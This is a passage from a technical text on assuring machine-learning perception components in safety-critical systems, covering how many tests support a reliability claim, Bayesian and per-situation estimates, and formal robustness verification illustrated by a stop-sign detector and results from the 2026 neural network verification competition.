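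### Tests without a failure

The simplest plan accepts the detector only if it passes every test. Suppose it misses a sign with probability *p* on each test and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The probability of *n* passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector with a true miss rate of *p* or more gets through with at most this probability, so the team chooses *n* large enough to make it 5% or less:

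(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

Claiming that the miss rate is below 5% requires 59 tests without a miss. A limit of 1% requires 299 such tests, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. For a small limit *p*, the number of tests is roughly 3/*p*, so lowering the limit by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many tests.

Engineers call this 95% confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this system's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

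The stop-sign detector is allowed to miss the sign in 5% of frames, so 59 independent frames without a miss would support the overall figure. Making the same claim for each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions takes 59 × 1,728 = 101,952 frames, and even a good detector would probably fail. A detector with a true miss rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, has a probability of 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, of passing all 59 tests for one combination, so it would fail in about 770 combinations. To have a 95% chance of passing in all 1,728, it would need a miss rate of about one in two million.

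A bad detector can also pass by chance. One that misses exactly 5% of signs in every combination would pass in about 84 of the 1,728. If the team then narrowed the ODD to those combinations, the detector would be no more reliable there than in the ones the team had excluded.

### Allowing a few failures

A plan with more tests can tolerate some misses and still keep out a detector with a 5% miss rate. If the plan allows *c* misses, the team looks for the smallest *n* at which such a detector has at most a 5% chance of missing *c* signs or fewer. The binomial distribution gives these values:

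| Misses allowed | Tests per combination | Chance of passing with a 1% miss rate | Tests for 1,728 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 101,952 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 160,704 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 214,272 |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 264,384 |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 312,768 |

Tripling the number of tests makes the plan much fairer to a good detector, although it would still fail in about 63 combinations.

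The team has to fix the number of allowed misses before testing starts. Suppose it plans 59 tests, sees one miss and runs 34 more so that it can use the second row of the table. This gives a detector with a 5% miss rate a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 4.8% to about 7.5%. Sequential plans allow such extensions but compensate by setting stricter limits from the start.

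### When the assumptions fail

Video frames are not independent. At thirty frames a second, 59 consecutive frames last about two seconds and usually show a single sign. If that sign is faded, the detector may miss it in all of them. If each sign contributes *m* frames, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign, then *N* frames carry about as much information as

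*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 150 frames of one sign and a correlation of 0.5, the 150 frames are worth about two.

Counting signs is simpler. The team could count an approach to a sign as a pass if the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of the frames, and then require a pass on each of 59 different signs. This supports the claim that the detector falls short on fewer than 5% of signs, which differs slightly from the original requirement but is easier to test properly. The signs must still come from different places and days, because the same fog could affect the results for all 59 if they were filmed on one foggy morning.

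The tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, so 59 passed tests in drizzle do not support a claim about reliability in snow.

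Reusing a test set also weakens the result. If a team tries 20 candidate models on the same 59 images, each model has a true miss rate of 5%, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one model passes. Similar models tend to miss the same images, which lowers the figure. The team can correct for reuse by allowing each candidate only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which raises the number of tests from 59 to 117. If developers study the missed images and retrain the model to recognise them, this correction does not help, and the team needs new images.

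*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, so the count of passes restarts from zero after retraining. The same applies after even a small repair. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the assessor regains confidence only after the repaired program has run for a long time without failing.

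### Using evidence from before the tests

Bayesian methods treat the unknown failure rate as a random quantity. The assessor updates a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each rate was before the tests, with the test results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, 58 passes without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%. This is almost the same number of tests as the classical method requires. Good evidence from development can reduce the number of tests needed.

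Nobody can justify every detail of a prior distribution, however, and with few or no failures in the tests those details strongly affect the result. The conservative Bayesian inference of Zhao and colleagues asks for less. The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%". Of all the prior distributions that fit the statement, the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the tests. If there are no failures, this worst case puts a probability of 80% on a rate of exactly 1% and the other 20% just above the limit that the team wants to claim. With prior confidence θ in a rate of at most ε, and a claimed limit *b*, the confidence after *n* passes is at least

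θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

For the stop-sign detector, with ε = 1% and *b* = 5%, prior confidence of 90% reduces the number of tests to 19, and 80% reduces it to 38. But 50% raises it to 72, more than the classical 59. The saving is therefore justified only to the extent that evidence supports the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the proportion of similar systems that passed the same checks and then proved safe in long use.

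*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the same approach to include doubts about independence by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. As passes accumulate, confidence in the claim rises at first and then falls, because a very long run of passes begins to suggest that the tests are all easy in the same way or that the oracle overlooks failures. Isolated failures can allow confidence to recover in the long run, because a failure followed by a pass rules out the extreme case in which all results are the same.

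A failure can also reduce confidence in a claim far more than a simple count suggests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can intervene needlessly or miss a danger. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails on fewer than about one in nine billion decisions. The monitor then runs without failure until confidence in the claimed limit reaches 95%, after which it fails once.

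After one failure, a finite number of further passes restores 95% confidence if the log doesn't record the type of failure, but if it does, there may be no number that is enough. For example, the prior evidence may leave open that a good monitor never misses a danger. On the most sceptical reading, a single missed danger then proves that the monitor is not good. An assessor who can defend a minimum rate for each type of failure avoids this problem, but in the example may still need about 10¹³ further passes, a thousand times as many as when types are ignored. For the stop-sign detector, this is a reason to log missed signs and false detections separately. Where old logs lack the types, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between types and using the lowest.

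### Very low failure rates

The 3/*p* rule shows why testing alone cannot support claims of the lowest failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a typical requirement for aircraft control, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 units they would still wait 114 years.

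Prior evidence does not close a gap this large. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts from ignorance and sees a program run for *t* hours without failure can give it even odds of running another *t* hours without failure. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, the assessor would have to more or less believe that figure before testing began. A good record with earlier products is weak support for such a belief. If all ten earlier products met the target, and the assessor had no other information, the estimated chance of the next one meeting it would be (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%.

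Simulation can make the number of tests manageable. A computer that simulates a thousand aircraft encounters a second would finish three billion in about five weeks. If the collision-avoidance network passed them all, the results would support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per encounter, but only for the kinds of encounter that the simulator generates. If one real encounter in a million is of a kind it never generates, the network could fail in all of those, and the real failure rate could be a thousand times higher than claimed.

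The argument against testing is much weaker for more modest targets. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, which Salako and Zhao use for the highest safety integrity level in the standard IEC 61508, takes just under 30,000 independent demands without a failure. This may be practical for an emergency shutdown system that testers can reset after each demand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at that level while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through testing. Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a team can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but he doubts that it is practical in every case. He also warns that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce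 risk.

### Bounds calculated from the training data

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data, calculated from its error on the training data. Such a bound would let a team do without a separate test set. But training picks the model that does best on the training data, so the bound has to allow for every model that training could have picked.

In its simplest form, the argument starts with one fixed model and *n* independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured error rate is more than *t* below the true one is at most exp(−2*nt*²). If training chooses among *M* possible models, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most *M* times as large. Setting the total to 5% gives

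*t* = √(ln(*M*/0.05) / (2*n*)).

A small network with 1,000 parameters of eight bits each can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different forms. With a million independent training examples, *t* is about 0.053, so the true error rate is at most 5.3 percentage points above the training error, which is a usable bound. For an image network with 25 million such parameters and the same million examples, *t* is about 8.3, or 830 percentage points. This bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing *t* to five percentage points would take about 28 billion independent images. More refined methods, such as first compressing the network, give tighter bounds for deep networks, but these are usually still much looser than the result of an ordinary test.

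An ordinary test avoids the problem because the model is fixed before anyone draws the test data, so *M* is 1. With ten thousand new images, *t* is then 1.2 points for a network of any size.

Some teams use simpler indicators instead, such as norms, which measure the overall size of a network's parameters. The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), lists misunderstanding of generalisation bounds among common pitfalls and warns that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A team that chose its model by such a measure could end up with one that generalises worse.

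### A probabilistic ODD as a stopping rule

Estimating one overall error rate takes far fewer tests than estimating 1,728 separate rates, but the result depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would report an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would report 86%. At Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%.

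Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the list of conditions in the ODD. There are too many combinations to enter a probability for each, so the modeller specifies how common each condition is on its own and uses simple functions to describe dependencies between conditions, such as summer days tending to be warmer. Algorithms then calculate the probability of each combination, and the team draws test cases at random from the resulting distribution.

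The number of tests follows from the limit *p*₀, the failure rate *p*₁ that the team expects (Wiesbrock suggests half the limit), and the two risks of rejecting a good model and accepting a bad one. If both risks are 5%, the formula is

*n* ≥ 1.645² × (√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

For a limit of 5% and an expected miss rate of 2.5%, this gives 606 tests. That is about ten times the zero-failure figure, but a detector that really misses 2.5% of signs now has about a 95% chance of passing.

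The team can also reuse old tests by weighting each result by its combination's share in the model divided by that combination's share in the test set. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would also arrive at 90.7%. But the 100 dogs carry three sevenths of the weight, so the 1,000 images give an estimate only about as precise as 335 images with the right mix would. Weighting cannot help with a combination that has no images in the old set.

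In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system fails to detect people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet its average failure rate just about meets the limit of 10⁻⁸. He proposes drawing separate tests for each group. This is right in principle, but showing a rate of 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million failure-free tests per group.

The evidence for the method is limited. Wiesbrock built a model of a simple railway environment with weather, track, signals, crossing roads and a few vehicles, and reports that a research project used a rudimentary version to create simulated scenes for testing an obstacle detector. This shows that engineers can build such a model and generate tests from it, but not whether the failure rate in those tests matches the rate on a real railway. He leaves a full trial and a comparison with conventional methods to future work.

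The stopping rule accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the model of the ODD. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 3% of signs in clear air and 30% in fog. If the model puts fog at 2% of driving, the expected miss rate is 3.5% and the detector meets its limit. If fog is actually 10% of driving, the miss rate is 5.7%, which exceeds the limit. Drawing more tests from the same model would narrow the uncertainty around 3.5% without correcting the error.

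### Estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and estimates the success rate separately for each. After *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). Its uncertainty score, 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), starts at 1 and shrinks as results accumulate. The method also combines the situations into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs.

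Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and remained less certain for rare situations, as they should. The simulation had a fixed failure rate in each situation and always reported the situation correctly, so these results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold.

They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on a large collection of American driving images and applied the method to the validation images. For people, the results included:

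| Situation | People found | Share found | CUBICS estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The poor result in fog is hard to see in the overall figure because 22 people hardly affect a total of 24,650. The combined CUBICS estimate is also 65.3%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple total because it includes the poorly tested situations and the uncertainty about how common each situation is.

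Herd and colleagues list fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where the detector appears adequate but needs more testing, but their results suggest it performs worse than that. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, so if the results are independent, the detector is clearly weaker in such fog than in daylight. The main reason to doubt their independence is that several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image.

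Errors in identifying the situation are a more serious problem, because they can make an estimate wrong while lowering its uncertainty score. Suppose that 1% of the clear daytime results are misclassified as fog at dawn or dusk. This adds about 42 results to the 22 genuine ones. By the formulas above, the estimate rises from 25% to about 51%, and the uncertainty score falls from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues reached a different conclusion after moving some of the clear-weather results into other situations. They found that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations without producing overconfident estimates.

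The same thing can happen without any outright mistake. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. A weather sensor that assigned a 1% probability to fog at dawn or dusk on every clear day would have this effect. A team could avoid it by counting a result toward a rare situation only when the sensor is nearly certain or a person has checked the image.

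Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations grows rapidly with each added condition, and that old results count as much as new ones even if the detector's performance drifts. If their 24,650 labelled people were spread evenly over as many combinations as the stop-sign table has, each combination would have about 14 people, far fewer than the 59 needed even if the detector never missed.

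## Mathematical proof of robustness

Testing a sample of frames helps estimate how a component will perform on other frames, but it cannot rule out a rare failing input. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. For example, a single proof can cover all images that differ from a given photograph by at most two brightness steps per pixel, which are too many for any computer to test one by one. However, someone has to write the property as a formula, and the computation may not finish.

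### The formula and the three answers

For a model *h*, an input *x* and a distance ε, local robustness is the statement that for every *x′*,

‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε ⇒ *h*(*x′*) ∈ *A*,

where *A* is the set of acceptable outputs. For images, the distance is usually either the largest change in any one pixel value or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. In practice, researchers often let *A* contain every output with the same top class as the model's output for *x*. Someone then has to check separately that this class is correct.

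Interest in robustness goes back to Szegedy and colleagues. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts their finding that imperceptible changes to an image's pixels could alter the output of even the most accurate networks.

A verifier is a program that takes the network, the region and the set *A*. It may report that the property is proved, produce a counterexample (a specific *x′* in the region with an unacceptable output), or give no answer, often because time ran out. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report of "proved" is harder to check. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for a safety case, because an unsound verifier can give false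 assurance, while an incomplete one only leaves questions open.

### Bounds and branches

Most leading verifiers calculate bounds on the output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU(*a*) is *a* if *a* is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is *y* < 1.5.

Interval bound propagation computes bounds one operation at a time. The two ReLU terms each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which does not rule out 1.5. The true maximum is 1. One term reaches 1 at *x* = 1 and the other at *x* = −1, so they cannot both equal 1 for the same input, but the intervals do not record this dependence.

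Branch-and-bound splits the range at *x* = 0. In the lower half, the first term is 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies in [0, 1]. The upper half gives the same result with the terms exchanged. Since *y* stays below 1.5 in both halves, the property is proved. If the property were *y* < 0.9, splitting could not prove it, and the verifier should instead find a counterexample such as *x* = 1.

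Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Instead of plain numbers, a verifier can use linear expressions in *x*. Between −1 and 1,

ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2.

When the verifier adds the two bounds, *x* cancels and leaves *y* ≤ 1. Linear bounds take more computation than intervals, but they can greatly reduce the number of splits.

In a larger network, the verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a neuron's ReLU is active or inactive. A neuron that stays active or inactive throughout the region needs no split. Each of the others can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so no known method avoids such growth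 in the worst case. Verifiers are still useful because good bounds often settle most cases early.

### Exact, approximate and probabilistic methods

Complete solvers translate the whole network into constraints. For a ReLU neuron with input *a* and output *b*, the constraint is that either *a* ≤ 0 and *b* = 0, or *a* ≥ 0 and *b* = *a*. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints but violate the property. If none exist, the property holds. Given unlimited time, such a solver always reaches an answer, but the number of either-or choices makes large networks impractical to verify this way.

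Abstract interpretation replaces the set of possible values at each layer with a simpler shape that encloses it. Intervals are the simplest example, and other shapes capture some of the dependences between neurons. The method is sound because the shape contains every possible output. It may also contain impossible outputs, which can leave the verification inconclusive. Adding branch-and-bound can make the method complete, but running times may be very long.

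A much quicker check uses a limit on the network's sensitivity. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes the usual form. Let *m* be the top class's lead in score over another class at *x*, and let *L* be a number such that this lead changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If *m* > *L*ε for every other class, every input within ε of *x* gets the same classification. The check takes milliseconds per input, but it often fails for inputs that are robust, because *L* must hold across the whole input space, including where the network is most sensitive.

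Randomised smoothing gives up certainty so that it can handle larger networks. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the class that the network returns most often. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network returns "stop sign" for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then returns "stop sign" for every image within the Euclidean distance

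*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

This is a theorem, but nobody knows *p* exactly, so the team has to estimate it from a sample. If the model classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "stop sign", then *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and *R* is about 2.46σ. The procedure therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate, so a team that certified 10,000 images might expect up to ten wrong ones.

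The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, so the car would have to run the network many times on every frame. The certified distance can also be small in practice. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, *R* is about 0.62. In a high-definition frame with six million values, brightening each value by a sixteenth of a step on the usual 255-step scale moves the image about that far. A larger σ extends the distance but also hides more of the sign.

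### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the broadest comparison of verifiers. The organisers run every tool on rented hardware of equal cost. Each case consists of one network, one property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 benchmarks in the regular track, with 467 networks and 3,373 cases. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

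The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs mainly on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 cases, or 94%, proving that the network had the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample that showed it did not in the other 1,182. It also solved all 245 cases in the extended track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half the teams voted to include in the regular track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved cases.

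SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then calculates bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the cases but produced only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, which accounts for some of the gap, but proofs clearly benefit more from advanced methods than counterexamples do.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks:

| Network's task | Input values | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
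|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Larger photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

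A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every case for the largest network, partly because some of those cases change only a single pixel. But it left more than a third of the cases unsolved for the vision transformers, which are over a thousand times smaller and contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The overall figure of 94% also depends on the choice of cases. Almost a third of them come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. It solved 91% of the remaining cases. For some image benchmarks, the proposers had removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the results are not an estimate of how many ordinary images a verifier could handle.

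The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to the stop-sign detector. The three networks classify German signs, with test accuracies of 82% to 96%, and most of their parameters can only be +1 or −1. The 45 test cases come from nine images, each with five limits on the change in pixel values. No tool proved robustness in any case, and α,β-CROWN refuted it in 36. Nine images are too few to establish a failure rate, but the results show that a network with high accuracy can lack local robustness.

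According to the tables in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular cases in 2025, or 95%. Several hard benchmarks moved from the extended track to the regular one, so the slight fall to 94% does not mean that the tool got worse. Its share over both tracks rose from 92% to 94%. It solved 160 of the 200 cases on photographs with 100 classes, up from 129, and 123 cases on vision transformers, down from 125. These comparisons are rough because the cases in a benchmark can change between years. The organisers hope to add benchmarks designed to track progress.

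### Wrong answers from verifiers

A correct proof or counterexample earns a tool 10 points, a wrong answer loses it 150, and no answer scores zero. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, which left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero for that benchmark. Despite the penalty, guessing gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right, but proofs used in a safety case need to be much more reliable than that.

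The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count a reported proof as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof may therefore go unnoticed. For example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the proposers had already removed the images for which an intensive search found one. Since ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, its vision-transformer proofs need independent confirmation.

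One benchmark tests verifiers by hiding counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN's only recorded error and eight of NeuralSAT's occurred on this benchmark. Errors can also come from software that a verifier relies on. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a fault in the verifier Marabou, which passed certain problems to a commercial optimiser. The optimiser could report that there was no counterexample where the researchers expected one.

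A team that uses a proof in a safety case therefore needs evidence that the verifier is reliable. Running two independently written tools helps. A better long-term solution, and one of the organisers' goals, is for each tool to output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

### Proof and rounding error

Even a correct proof of robustness may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which can vary between machines or even between runs.

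Manino and colleagues show how rounding can break a property that is true in theory. The function SoftSign, *x*/(|*x*| + 1), never decreases as *x* grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at *x* = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger *x*, because the computer rounds the denominator up. Although the difference is tiny, a proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases is not valid for the program.

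Because of rounding, some counterexamples in the 2025 competition violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers published two rankings. One required an exact violation, and the other allowed a tolerance of one in a million. A tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases that involved sorting photographs into 100 classes, while the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples in 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. NNV had no wrong answers in the exact ranking but 19 in the regular track of the ranking with a tolerance.

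Allowing a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool may prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the loosened version, and both are right. Under the 2026 rule, the organisers run each counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input must lie exactly within the stated region. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrides any contrary proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the reference software also rounds.

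Murray measured how much a network's rounding errors matter when the certifier's own calculations are exact and formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found inputs that the certifier wrongly certified, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances normally used (at least 0.14), a search around every certified test image found no failures. He then altered one network to magnify its rounding errors. Its accuracy hardly changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search found failures near 24 of them.

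Rounding is probably a minor risk for an ordinarily trained network, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish such a network from one with large rounding errors. Murray addresses this by requiring a larger lead for the top class, enough to cover the greatest possible effect of rounding. Most of his networks lost few certificates as a result. The theory covers only simple feed-forward networks so far, and the program that applies it is not formally verified.

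Verifying the program code is more direct, but current tools are not ready for it. Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 small programs taken from neural networks. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%. The stop-sign detector needs even more caution, because converting the network to the inference model changes it far more than ordinary rounding does.

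### From a proof to a safety claim

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Teams that follow it still have to justify the property they prove. In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning, including for collision avoidance, and recommends new AI-specific standards.

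For the stop-sign detector, the main difficulty is that a proof for small pixel changes covers only very thin fog. A simple model of fog mixes every pixel with light grey. If the grey has a value of 204 on the scale from 0 to 255 and makes up a share *t* of the mixture, the value of a black pixel rises by 204*t*. A proof that allows each pixel to change by two steps on this scale covers fog only up to about *t* = 1%, and one that allows eight steps covers it up to about 4%, which a driver would still hardly notice.

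Training networks to make robustness easier to prove over larger distances lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained this way. On small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of two steps for 66% of all images. With training for eight steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. A team could hardly accept losing so much accuracy to protect against fog too faint to notice.

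Proofs for a thousand photographs also cover only a thousand small regions around those photographs, and a new frame from the car will almost certainly lie outside all of them. The share of photographs with a proof is therefore a statistic like any other test result, and it needs a representative sample. The car could run a quick check such as Murray's on every new frame, but this would establish only that the output is stable around that frame.

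Finally, a proof may establish the wrong property. A useless detector that reports a stop sign in every image is perfectly robust on photographs of stop signs. One competition benchmark uses a simplified object detector and tests whether at least one box keeps identifying the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, which is encouraging for detectors, although the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. But the property allows any number of extra boxes around nonexistent objects, so proving it would not support the requirement that false detections stay below 1%.

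### Proofs over physical conditions

A team can answer the objection about fog by choosing a better region. In the fog model above, the photograph is fixed and only *t* varies. The team can add a layer that computes the foggy image from *t*, then use a verifier to try to prove that the sign remains detected for every *t* from 0 to 0.5. The combined network has one input, however many pixels the image has. Much the same method works for brightness, but rotation is harder because each pixel's value depends on the angle in a more complicated way.

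The competition includes a benchmark of this kind for an indoor robot's camera, which moves forwards or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted six. However, the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, a car at 50 km/h travels about 46 centimetres between two frames. The benchmark also represents each movement as a separate range of values for every pixel, which includes many images that no camera movement could produce. This probably makes robustness to larger movements much harder to prove.

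A generative model can represent changes that have no simple formula. In one benchmark, a generative model produces slanted versions of handwritten digits and passes them to a classifier. The verifier treats the two networks as one. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs. Another benchmark replaces the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a generative model, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Proofs of this kind cover every image that the generative model can produce within the stated ranges. Whether real cameras produce similar images is an empirical question, as it is for the synthetic rain and snow in a data set.

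### Collision avoidance

If a network has few inputs, a proof can cover a whole range of operating conditions without starting from samples. The competition's 45 ACAS Xu networks, which belong to the same family as HCAS and VCAS, each have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the encounter. A typical property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The verifier has to prove this for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges.

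The benchmark has ten properties and 186 cases. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per case, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Computation is no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size.

The ten properties cover only parts of the input space, and each concerns a single advisory, so the 139 proofs do not establish that two aircraft stay apart. Nor would the 47 counterexamples necessarily lead to a collision, because the encounter may never occur or a later advisory may correct the mistake. A new benchmark contains 50 monotonicity properties, which require an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. Several tools refuted all 50. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the properties, so it is unclear whether a good collision-avoidance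 network should satisfy them.

A claim about safety over time has to account for how the aircraft or robot moves. One benchmark does this for control tasks with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. An additional network marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller always leads from one marked state to another. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays within the limits indefinitely. α,β-CROWN proved that both conditions hold in six of the twelve cases and refuted this in the other six.

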